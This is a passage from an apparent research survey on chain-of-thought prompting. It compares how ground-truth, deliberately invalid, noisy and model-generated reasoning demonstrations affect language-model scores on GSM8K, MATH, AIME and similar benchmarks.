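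Pushkin and colleagues found outright losses on GSM8K. Their demonstrations were random problems from the training set with the dataset's own solutions, which makes them ground-truth reasoning in the strict sense. The table compares them with two prompts that contain no examples, in percent:

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with dataset demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
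| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The last column favours demonstrations, because each figure is the best of twenty combinations of prompt, number of examples and marking method. Its scores are still lower than those in the middle column for all three models. Demonstrations raised Llama's score by 13 points over the bare question, but one sentence raised it by 14. Mathstral, which its developer had trained specifically for mathematics, scored about 10 points lower with demonstrations than with the bare question. The developer had reported 77.1% with demonstrations, which is at least 9 points below what Mathstral could do unaided, so here ground-truth demonstrations deflated the score.

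Pushkin and colleagues explain the loss as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A demonstration guides the model towards step-by-step reasoning, but it also imposes a style, a format and extra text. A model that reasons step by step without a demonstration gets only the distraction. They tested three models from 2024 on one benchmark, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other models, though Cheng and colleagues' results on MATH agree with its direction.

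Demonstrations still matter a good deal for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, found that both the quality and the length of demonstrated reasoning could substantially change scores. Longer demonstrations generally helped on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The developers dropped demonstrations on harder problems because examples can constrain how long a model reasons. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse without examples, so the test was less informative about those two models.

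Scores may also depend on how well the examples fit the benchmark. *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper on a small model, used MATH-style examples for every mathematics test. Prompting the base model to think at length raised its score from 60.7% to 73.4% on MATH-500 but lowered it from 80.5% to 46.1% on GSM8K. The paper suggests that MATH-style examples may suit GSM8K poorly, but it doesn't report a run with other examples that would confirm this.

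### Reasoning models

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer, need better examples than the short solutions in old datasets. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 with long reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

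All five models scored lower on both benchmarks when given demonstrations. On AIME, one demonstration reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three. An unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the drop, because two of the models had learned to reason from this same kind of text.

Wang and colleagues describe these traces as high-quality and even optimal, but a model wrote them and nothing guarantees that each step is correct, so they are not certified ground truth. The experiment shows that reasoning from a stronger model can lower scores, but not whether equally long reasoning that someone had checked line by line would lower them as much.

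Wang and colleagues identify two ways the demonstrations misled the models. In the first, a model treats a similar question as identical and copies steps from it. One AIME problem asks about eight-digit numbers that contain the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example used the same digits for a different purpose, splitting them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model carried this over and required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each.

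That conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. They cannot differ by an odd number, because their total is even. They cannot differ by 22 either, because one group would then add up to 7, and even the four smallest digits add up to 10. The case is therefore a better example of borrowing without a derivation than of an error caused by borrowing.

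In the second way, the model fails to transfer a useful strategy. A problem about a row of 16 chairs requires that no occupied chair has occupied chairs on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The example, which dealt with forbidden pairs, turned an abstract rule into an explicit list of forbidden patterns. The model made no such list and simplified the rule to "no two adjacent". This is clearly an error, but it could equally be called copying the example's focus on pairs.

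As a quick remedy, they tried answering in two steps. The model first writes its reasoning with the demonstrations in view, then gives its answer from a prompt that contains only the question and that reasoning. In the notation used earlier, this changes the second factor and leaves the first alone:

p(r | x, D) · p(y | x, r, D) becomes p(r | x, D) · p(y | x, r)

The change raised scores above those from the ordinary prompt with one demonstration, but they stayed below the scores without demonstrations. Some of the harm must therefore come through the reasoning itself.

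A longer procedure scored higher than prompting without demonstrations. The model compares the example question with the test question, notes which ideas might transfer, and then reasons about the test question without seeing the example's solution. On AIME, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0% to 48.0%, and to 51.3% with added rounds of self-correction. But the same model scored 52.0% without demonstrations when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and took the most common one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation.

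A later experiment found almost no harm from placing examples before the question. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, gave five small reasoning models similar solved problems from a synthetic collection, either before the question or at intervals during the reasoning. As a control, they also inserted random examples during the reasoning. These are the percentages on AIME 2025:

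| Model | No examples | Three similar, before the question | Random, during reasoning | Similar, during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.8 | 20.0 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

AIME has 30 problems and each figure is an average over three runs, so one correct answer is worth 1.1 points. The first two columns differ by only one or two answers out of 90. Examples inserted during the reasoning helped every model, but random ones also helped four of the five, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from interrupting the model and making it continue. Relevance accounts for the 1 to 8 point difference between the last two columns. This difference does not seem to come from copied answers, because accuracy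 held up in a check that excluded every example whose answer matched the test problem's.

At least two differences between the examples might explain why Wang and colleagues found large falls in scores and Singh and colleagues found none. DeepSeek-R1's traces are long and exploratory, while the synthetic collection contains finished solutions. Singh and colleagues also removed problems that were nearly identical to a test question, which are the ones a model is most likely to copy from. Neither paper tests these explanations. The baselines also differ. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.0% on AIME 2025 in one paper and 24.4% in the other, a bigger gap than most of the effects either paper measured.

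Demonstrations do not always harm reasoning models, which may benefit when the prompt includes many of them. Chung and colleagues found that dozens or hundreds of demonstrations with reasoning helped mainly reasoning-oriented models and gave unstable results for others.

### Where reasoning itself is the problem

Models still benefit from writing out their reasoning on these benchmarks, even though demonstrations have become less useful. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without written reasoning, which added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH. One Qwen model went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the effect was between zero and 4.6 points once the researchers had extracted the answers correctly. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Pushkin and colleagues show only that current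 models no longer need examples to start reasoning about mathematics.

Reasoning lowers scores on some tasks. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets that require finding a rule that connects inputs to outputs, such as a transformation of a coloured grid or a translation into an invented language. Models scored 5.1 points higher on average when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. That is a relative improvement of about 20%, which implies averages of around 30% and 25%. The gap grew with the number of demonstrations.

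The demonstrations in these experiments were input-output pairs without reasoning, and they were the same in both conditions. Only the instruction to reason before answering differed, so this result does not show the effect of reasoning demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. First, reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer, which by itself lowers accuracy. When they told models to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally declined as the recitation got longer. Second, models are bad at stating the rule behind the examples. On one dataset of invented commands, models found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right. They evidently picked up some patterns from the examples that they could not state.

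Demonstrations with correct reasoning might close the gap, but the reasoning would have to state the rule that the model is supposed to discover. The score would then measure only whether the model can apply a rule it has been told.

Examples without reasoning remain valuable on tasks of this kind, even for recent commercial models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three such models on navigating a graph of fruit names using information in the prompt, with instructions to answer without an explanation. The models benefited substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. The examples provide the evidence the model needs for this task, so a zero-shot score would be a poor measure of its ability.

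### Teaching or bringing out an ability

When demonstrations raise a score, the model may have learned something from them, or they may have brought out an ability it already had. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, argue that prompts with worked examples make these two explanations hard to tell apart, because the people who write the prompts put their own knowledge of the task into them. Wang and Zhou therefore looked for a way to get a model to reason without giving it examples or asking it to reason.

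A model normally continues with the most probable token at each step. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and let the model continue normally from each, which gave ten different responses. To choose among them, they measured the model's confidence in each final answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at that position. They call the method *CoT-decoding*, decoding being the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

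In one example, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, could solve a problem that its most probable response got wrong. The problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The most probable response gives $60 without any working, with a Δ of 0.03. The tenth response begins "We can calculate", works through the discount and reaches the correct $64, with a Δ of 0.99.

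CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's score on the full GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. The instruction-tuned version scored 67.8% with ordinary decoding. Wang and Zhou conclude that, for mathematics at this level, prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model could already do. The 63.2% figure probably underestimates PaLM-2 Large's unaided ability, since asking it to think step by step, also without examples, yielded 75.1%.

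*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) obtained a similar effect by fixing the first few characters of the response. When the response began with "To", an opening found by a search, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 43.6% to 65.6% on MATH-500. Without the cue, the model already solved 85.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. One word can't teach the model algebra, so the 22-point gain must come from making good reasoning more likely. If worked examples had produced the same gain, an evaluator might easily have concluded that they taught the model how to solve the problems.

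On artificial tasks, demonstrations do more to teach the model how to reason. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM-2 Large could usually reason correctly without them when a problem needed one or two steps, but began to struggle at three or more. In multi-step arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations. In Web of Lies, where each person says whether the previous one lies or tells the truth, it lost track of who was truthful, and CoT-decoding raised its score on the longest version only from 53.6% to 57.6%. The standard worked examples for this task show the model how to record each person's status before moving on to the next, and the model usually just imitates that pattern. A high score with those examples is good evidence that a model can follow a method people devised for it, but much weaker evidence that it would have come up with the method itself.

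## Experiments that damage the demonstrated reasoning

If a model scores well because the reasoning in its demonstrations is correct, it should score worse when that reasoning is damaged and the rest of the prompt stays the same. With the damaged demonstrations written as D_B, the difference S(D_G) − S(D_B) roughly measures how much the correctness of the steps contributes, because the effects of what the two prompts share (the questions, the layout, the approximate length of the solutions) cancel out. This difference is often small on school arithmetic and similar tasks, but it can be almost all of the gain from the demonstrations on tasks where the model depends on the prompt for its method.

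### Invalid steps and sound answers

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They used 800 problems from GSM8K and the 125 questions of Bamboogle, which require combining several facts. They started from hand-written demonstrations that earlier researchers had published, eight for arithmetic and four for the factual questions. In each one they kept the opening steps, which restate facts from the question, and rewrote the rest by hand so that it no longer led to the answer. One of the arithmetic demonstrations looks like this in paraphrase:

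> Question: Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many are left?
> Correct reasoning: Together they have 32 + 42 = 74. Eating 35 leaves 74 − 35 = 39.
> Invalid reasoning: The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left.
> Answer: 39

The first invalid step is true but useless, and the 6 isn't derived from anything. With eight demonstrations like this, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% when the reasoning was correct. On Bamboogle, its score for overlap with the right answer fell from 45.2 to 39.4. When the model got a problem right, its own reasoning was nearly always sound rather than an imitation of the bad logic. In one problem, Julie reads 12 pages of a 120-page book one day and twice as many the next, then wants to read half the remaining pages. After the invalid demonstrations, the model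 correctly calculated that she read 24 pages on the second day and 36 in total, which left 84, and that half of those is 42.

Wang, Min and colleagues summarise this result by saying that the invalid demonstrations kept 80 to 90% of the performance. That figure is correct, but it includes points the model would have scored without any demonstrated reasoning. With demonstrations that contained only answers, the model scored 15.4% on GSM8K and 20.6 on Bamboogle. The invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain that valid reasoning added to that score on GSM8K, and 76% on Bamboogle.

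Even that comparison favors the invalid demonstrations, because a model that sees only answers tends not to reason at all. A fairer baseline is Kojima and colleagues' result for the same model with "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations. Correct demonstrations raised the GSM8K score only 8 points above that baseline, and making them invalid lowers it by 9. The two papers used slightly different prompts and problem sets, but their scores with correct demonstrations agree almost exactly. The invalid demonstrations therefore seem to have helped about as much as simply asking the model to reason.

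On GSM8K, the model solved 134 problems only with correct reasoning in the prompt and 62 only with invalid reasoning. If validity made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. This suggests a systematic difference between the two kinds of demonstration, although the paper concludes that there is little chance of one, partly because the model solved some problems only with the invalid demonstrations. On Bamboogle the split was 14 to 6, which could be chance. Wrong final answers may also explain some of the loss, since they appear in one of the eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations and two of the four invalid factual ones.

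### Relevance and order

Wang, Min and colleagues then damaged correct demonstrations in other ways. They treated the numbers in a trace and the wording around them as separate parts. To make the numbers irrelevant, they replaced Leah's 32, 42 and 35 with 19, 31 and 29 in the reasoning, while the question stayed the same. To make the wording irrelevant, they kept the numbers but put them into a story about how long Patricia's hair should be. To destroy the order, they shuffled one part or the other, so that a total might appear before the numbers it adds up. These are the scores on GSM8K, in percent:

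| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
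| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

For the first three models, irrelevant reasoning lowered scores far more than invalid reasoning did. When both parts were irrelevant, text-davinci-002 scored lower than with demonstrations that gave only answers. The researchers read 20 of its responses, and 15 contained reasoning unrelated to the question, like the reasoning in the demonstrations. Many of these were about cats and dogs or passengers on buses. The irrelevant numbers also changed the demonstrations' final answers (Leah ends up with 21 chocolates), so this condition changes more than the reasoning.

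The paper concludes that validity matters little, while relevance and order matter a lot. That contrast is slightly overstated, because all the damaged versions are invalid, just in different ways. A calculation about Patricia's hair, for example, is not a valid solution to Leah's problem either. The models performed fairly well when shown a wrong derivation, as long as it started from the facts in the question and moved forward one step at a time. Correct reasoning usually does both, so an evaluator who uses it gets these properties without adding them separately.

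Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. None of the damage to the demonstrated reasoning made any real difference to its GSM8K score. The demonstrations evidently served only as a signal to reason, so even nonsensical ones worked.

### Wrong facts and strange grammar

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, made smaller changes, such as writing 5 + 3 = 7 or getting a date wrong by a few days. They also rewrote correct reasoning in the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"). Their main model was a PaLM with 62 billion parameters, and these are its scores in percent:

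| Task | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Wrong steps | Correct steps, Yoda's grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 | not tested |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 |

Wrong steps had little effect on three of the four tasks. On the date task, writing the demonstrations in strange grammar removed their whole benefit, even though every step was still correct. When the researchers reduced the GSM8K demonstrations to bare, correct equations such as 5 + (2 × 2) = 9, the model scored 10.0%, no better than with answers alone.

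The sports task is the exception. The model must judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The standard trace names the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then answers yes if they match. When the demonstrations named a wrong sport, such as soccer for basketball, accuracy fell to slightly below chance. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. That would make sense if the change reversed the rule, so that the demonstrations answered yes when the two sports differed, whereas one wrong sum in a word problem leaves the method intact.

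Critics objected that these experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, wrote invalid demonstrations for all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had scored below the average person. One demonstration, for evaluating "not ( ( not not True ) )", reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, but still ends with the correct answer, False. Averaged over all tasks, Codex scored highest with valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning, and lowest with answers alone.

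This extends the finding to harder tasks, but Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and results varied a lot between tasks. The Boolean demonstration also kept its correct opening lines, which give the order of operations and the rule that brackets are evaluated first. Codex could have learned the procedure from those lines and ignored the remark about English.

While preparing the prompts, they found that the published "correct" demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, −41 becomes −61 partway through a calculation that still ends on the right answer. The people who wrote the demonstrations confirmed the errors. Many scores that researchers take to reflect correct human reasoning may therefore come from prompts nobody had checked line by line.

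### Errors that do harm

Zhou and colleagues got a very different result with their column-addition prompts, which spell out every digit and carry. They changed one digit in the calculation for a step and left everything else as it was. Codex's accuracy fell slightly when a minority of steps had such an error, and to nearly zero when every step did. With the original prompt, whenever Codex answered a sum correctly, all its intermediate steps were also correct. Both results suggest that Codex was following the procedure in the prompt, whether or not that procedure was correct.

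Errors can also do serious harm when all the correct steps are still there. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, built a dataset, NoRa, by inserting extra sentences between the steps of correct solutions. The questions and final answers stay correct. Some insertions are true but irrelevant, such as a list of the world's oceans in the middle of a sum. Others are errors, such as 5 + 9 = 14 in a base-9 calculation, where the digit 9 doesn't exist. The table gives GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy with three demonstrations. The middle columns average over three levels of noise, and the last column gives the highest level, at which six of the fourteen steps in a base-9 solution are errors.

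| Task | No demonstrations | Correct | Irrelevant insertions | Errors inserted | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Commands to action codes | 8.8 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| The same, longer commands | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 28.3 |

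In base 9, the errors removed about 85% of what the demonstrations had added, and at the highest error level the model did worse than with no demonstrations. Even the irrelevant insertions lowered accuracy by 14 points, although nothing in those prompts was false. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to three raised accuracy from 24.8% to 46.4% when the reasoning was correct, but lowered it from 11.3% to 6.0% when the reasoning had the most errors. Jiao and colleagues similarly found that more demonstrations bring a model closer to whatever method they indicate, correct or not.

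Zhou, Tao and colleagues also swapped the traces among the three demonstrations, so that each question came with another question's solution. In base 9 the model still scored 34.5%, far more than with errors inserted. A solution to a different sum still shows how to add in base 9, whereas the inserted errors interfere with the method, perhaps because they push the model towards base-10 arithmetic, which it does much better.

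### What distinguishes the harmful cases

Familiarity explains much of the pattern but not all of it. A model that has seen many word problems can ignore a bad example of one, while a model adding in base 9 has little else to rely on. But without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 was nearly as bad at the action codes as at base 9, and errors in the demonstrations removed only about a quarter of what it had gained from them. The questions and answers may show the code well enough by themselves, since swapping the traces also made no difference on the shorter commands. On family relations, GPT-3.5 did tolerably without demonstrations, and demonstrations with errors pushed its score below that level.

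It also matters whether the errors are consistent with each other. In the worked example of the Bayesian theory, a model with a prior probability of 0.95 for the right method scored 62% without demonstrations. If broken traces provide no evidence about the method, it still scores 62%. But if every trace is ten times as likely under one wrong method as under the right one, two traces reduce the probability of the right method to 0.16 and the score to about 10%. The invalid traces that Wang, Min and colleagues wrote go wrong in eight unrelated ways, so no single wrong method accounts for them, whereas the errors that Zhou and colleagues repeated at every step are consistent with each other.

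Consistent errors can still be harmless if the model has better evidence elsewhere. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Their prompt described a shift of 13 and gave one worked example. When they changed the example to use a shift of 14, or replaced the decoded letters in its steps with random ones, GPT-4 did about as well as before. The prompt still stated the correct rule, and a shift of 13 is by far the most common one in internet text, so GPT-4 had stronger evidence than the one faulty example.

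Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, tested how damaged demonstrations affect different prompting methods. GPT-4o drafted demonstrations for mathematics, common sense and logic, and people checked them. The researchers then deleted, repeated or reordered steps, shifted numbers slightly, and reversed connectives so that "therefore" became "however". With ordinary step-by-step demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's performance usually fell very little. It fell most with two methods that get a model to reason in extremely short notes, especially on mathematics. The model and questions were the same throughout, so familiarity with the task cannot explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that the short methods depend heavily on surface patterns in the examples. A model has less need to copy the examples when it reasons at its usual length than when it has to pick up an unusual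 style from them.

### What a small loss can show

The share of its score that a model keeps with broken demonstrations depends heavily on what it already knew. If broken traces again carry no information about the method, the model with a prior of 0.95 scores 66% with two correct demonstrations and 62% with two broken ones, so it keeps about 95% of its score. A model with a prior of 0.2 scores 63% and 13%, so it keeps about a fifth, even though the correct demonstrations contain the same information in both cases. Wang, Min and colleagues similarly suggest that their test roughly measures a model's prior knowledge, and they recommend testing few-shot reasoning on tasks where models have less of it.

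A small loss on GSM8K is therefore good evidence that correct steps add little, beyond their structure, to a model that can already solve such problems, but not that correct steps are useless in general. It also doesn't rule out structure leakage. The invalid solution to Leah's problem still shows that the answer takes a couple of steps of arithmetic on the numbers given. If that information inflates scores, it does so with both valid and invalid demonstrations, so the difference between the two scores doesn't reveal it.

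Nearly all these results come from now-obsolete models, including text-davinci-002, PaLM, Codex and GPT-3.5. The newest model, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small one from 2024, and none of the experiments used a reasoning model. On familiar tasks, errors in demonstrations probably matter even less now. Demonstrations with invalid reasoning lowered GSM8K scores by 9 points for text-davinci-002 but only 3 for its successor, and Cheng and colleagues' tests with damaged demonstrations support the same conclusion.

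The same may not hold for unfamiliar tasks. Of the four models that Zhou, Tao and colleagues tested in base 9, Gemini-Pro gained the most from correct demonstrations and lost the most from faulty ones. A medium level of errors reduced its score from 88.0% to 21.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 46.4% to 10.1%. A model that is better at following a demonstrated method may also follow a wrong one more closely, unless it detects the mistake.

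These experiments also do not show that self-generated reasoning would do as well as ground truth, even though nonsense does nearly as well. The nonsense was made by carefully editing human-written solutions, and it keeps the original opening, the approximate length and, in most cases, the right answer. A model's own trace may skip steps or wander, and a model that gets the task wrong may repeat the same mistake in every trace, the kind of error that ruined performance on column addition. Discarding traces with wrong answers might not help, because faulty reasoning can still end in the right answer, as every faulty trace in NoRa does. However, a model's own traces are in its usual wording, which could be an advantage, since Yoda's grammar did more harm than false dates on the date task. The experiments therefore give reasons to expect a difference in either direction, and only a direct comparison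 can show which effect is larger.

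## Direct comparisons of ground-truth and self-generated reasoning

Several groups have compared the two kinds of demonstration directly. When the example questions stay the same, models usually score about as well with their own reasoning as with reasoning from people or datasets, and often two to four points better. Larger differences, in both directions, come mostly from experiments that also changed the example questions.

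### Swapping only the reasoning

*Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* has the cleanest design. For each task, the researchers took four to six training examples with human-written reasoning. To replace the reasoning in one example, they showed PaLM the others, sampled 1,024 solutions to that example's question, kept those that ended in the right answer and picked one at random. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

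In one example, the question is whether a caption about children smiling and waving at a camera implies that the children are frowning. The reason given in the human trace is that nobody can smile and frown at once, while the reason in one of PaLM's traces is only that smiling and frowning are opposites. Swapping human traces for PaLM's own changed its scores substantially on four language tasks, and PaLM often scored higher with its own traces. On three of the four tasks, it scored lower when the examples included human reasoning than when the same examples had no reasoning.

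A related experiment covered more tasks. For each test question, the researchers collected answers from 40 prompts and took the most common answer. In one condition the prompts contained only human reasoning, in varying order, and in the other each prompt contained one model-written trace. PaLM's scores in the two conditions mostly differed by less than three points. With model-written traces, it scored 2.9 points higher on e-SNLI and 0.7 points lower on GSM8K.

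The exception was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. PaLM scored 62.1% with human reasoning, 66.5% when one trace per prompt was model-written, and 72.1% when all of them were. A version of GPT-3 scored 56.4%, 57.1% and 68.0% in the same three conditions. With a single prompt, adding human reasoning to the examples lowered that GPT-3 model's score from 65.5% to 55.5%, which is not much better than guessing.

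PaLM was shown human traces when it wrote its own, and the researchers noticed that it tended to copy the human patterns. This keeps differences in style small, which makes the comparison cleaner, but it may also hide some of the effect of reasoning that a model writes entirely in its own style.

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-EXPLAIN*, replaced all the human reasoning at once. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo five example questions with their answers, asked it to explain each answer, and used these explanations as demonstrations for the same model. The human version had the same five questions. These are the scores, in percent, on two sets of medical exam questions and on StrategyQA:

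| Demonstrations | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a request to reason | 51.1 | 60.6 | 45.6 |
| Answers only | 51.7 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| Human reasoning | 53.1 | 61.7 | 56.1 |
| Own reasoning, after seeing the right answer | 56.6 | 63.7 | 59.7 |
| Own reasoning, after seeing a wrong answer | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 |

The model's own reasoning scored 2.0 to 3.6 points higher than human reasoning. On MedQA, 2.0 points is about 25 of 1,273 questions, so some of that difference may be chance, but all three results favor the model's own reasoning. The first two StrategyQA scores are lower than random guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the marking missed some answers.

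Asking the model to explain wrong answers lowered scores by at most 0.6 points, and the model still scored higher with these explanations than with the human ones. The advantage therefore can't come mainly from correct steps or from access to the answer key.

Zhao and colleagues think the difference comes from familiarity, because a model's explanation resembles the text from which it learned the relevant facts. As evidence, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer to an example question when given the explanation. This averaged 99.96% with model-written explanations and 89.05% with human ones. But a model that already has the answer may state it more explicitly in its explanation, which would make the answer easier to predict whatever the style. The two kinds of explanation also shared little wording, and the human ones varied more in length, so the experiment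 can't show which of these differences mattered.

### When the model also supplies the questions

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* while developing Medprompt, a prompting method for GPT-4. With five fixed examples, GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA with reasoning that clinicians had written for a Google medical model, and 86.9% with its own reasoning, which the researchers had filtered to keep only reasoning that reached the correct answer. The difference is about 39 questions. Nori and colleagues don't say whether both prompts used the same five questions, so better examples may explain part of the difference.

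GPT-4's traces were longer than the clinicians' and went in smaller steps, but they were not always correct. In one printed example, the question is which muscle can help when a runner's ribs are stuck in the exhaled position. The clinicians chose the pectoralis minor because of where it attaches. GPT-4's trace has the same answer, but the reason given is that the muscle can pull the ribs down, when it actually helps by lifting them. A filter that checks only answers will keep a trace like this.

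Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had the model write its examples from scratch. Given a test question, it first invented four or five similar questions and solved them. These became the demonstrations for that test question, without any check against an answer key. The table compares them with the same number of human demonstrations, in percent (C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions):

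| Benchmark | GPT-3.5, human | GPT-3.5, own | GPT-4, human | GPT-4, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 33.5 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| ARC | 87.9 | 86.9 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 71.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| C-Eval | 53.1 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

The model's own demonstrations did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. As in other experiments, the totals were similar even though many individual outcomes changed. GPT-3.5 got about 22% of GSM8K problems right with one kind of demonstration and wrong with the other, roughly 11% in each direction.

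Weaker models in the GPT-3.5 family did worse with their own examples than with human ones, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models wrote poor examples. The researchers also read the examples that GPT-3.5 itself wrote for 20 GSM8K questions it answered correctly and 20 it answered incorrectly. All five examples were correct for 13 of the questions it got right, but for only 2 of those it got wrong. Faulty examples may have caused some of the errors. But a hard question also leads a model to write hard examples, so the question's difficulty could explain both the faulty examples and the wrong answers.

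Auto-CoT, another method that uses no answer key, groups a benchmark's questions by topic and has the model reason through one from each group. Li and colleagues found that it scored within 0.1 points of human demonstrations on both GSM8K and ARC. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it scored within 0.6 points of human reasoning on the medical questions and 3.4 points below it on StrategyQA.

When a model invents its own examples, the act of inventing them may help by itself. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, compared two ways of using self-written examples. In the first, the model invented a problem, solved it and went straight on to the test question. In the second, it received a self-written example as finished text, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt. GPT-4o scored 54.6% on GSM8K in the first condition, 50.5% in the second and 49.9% with no example. (The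 scores are low because the model had to answer without written reasoning.)

To test whether the examples from the first condition were just better, Gwak and colleagues gave GPT-4o those same examples as finished text. It then scored 52.2% on GSM8K, keeping about half of the original gain. On MATH, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The effect was smaller when models reasoned before answering. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with no example, 76.6% when it wrote one before solving the problem, and 72.9% when it read one as finished text. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 78.2%, 79.1% and 78.7% in the same three conditions.

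When a model writes an example and answers the test question in the same output, it benefits in a way that has little to do with the example's reasoning. A fair comparison therefore presents both self-generated and ground-truth demonstrations as finished text.

### Dozens of demonstrations

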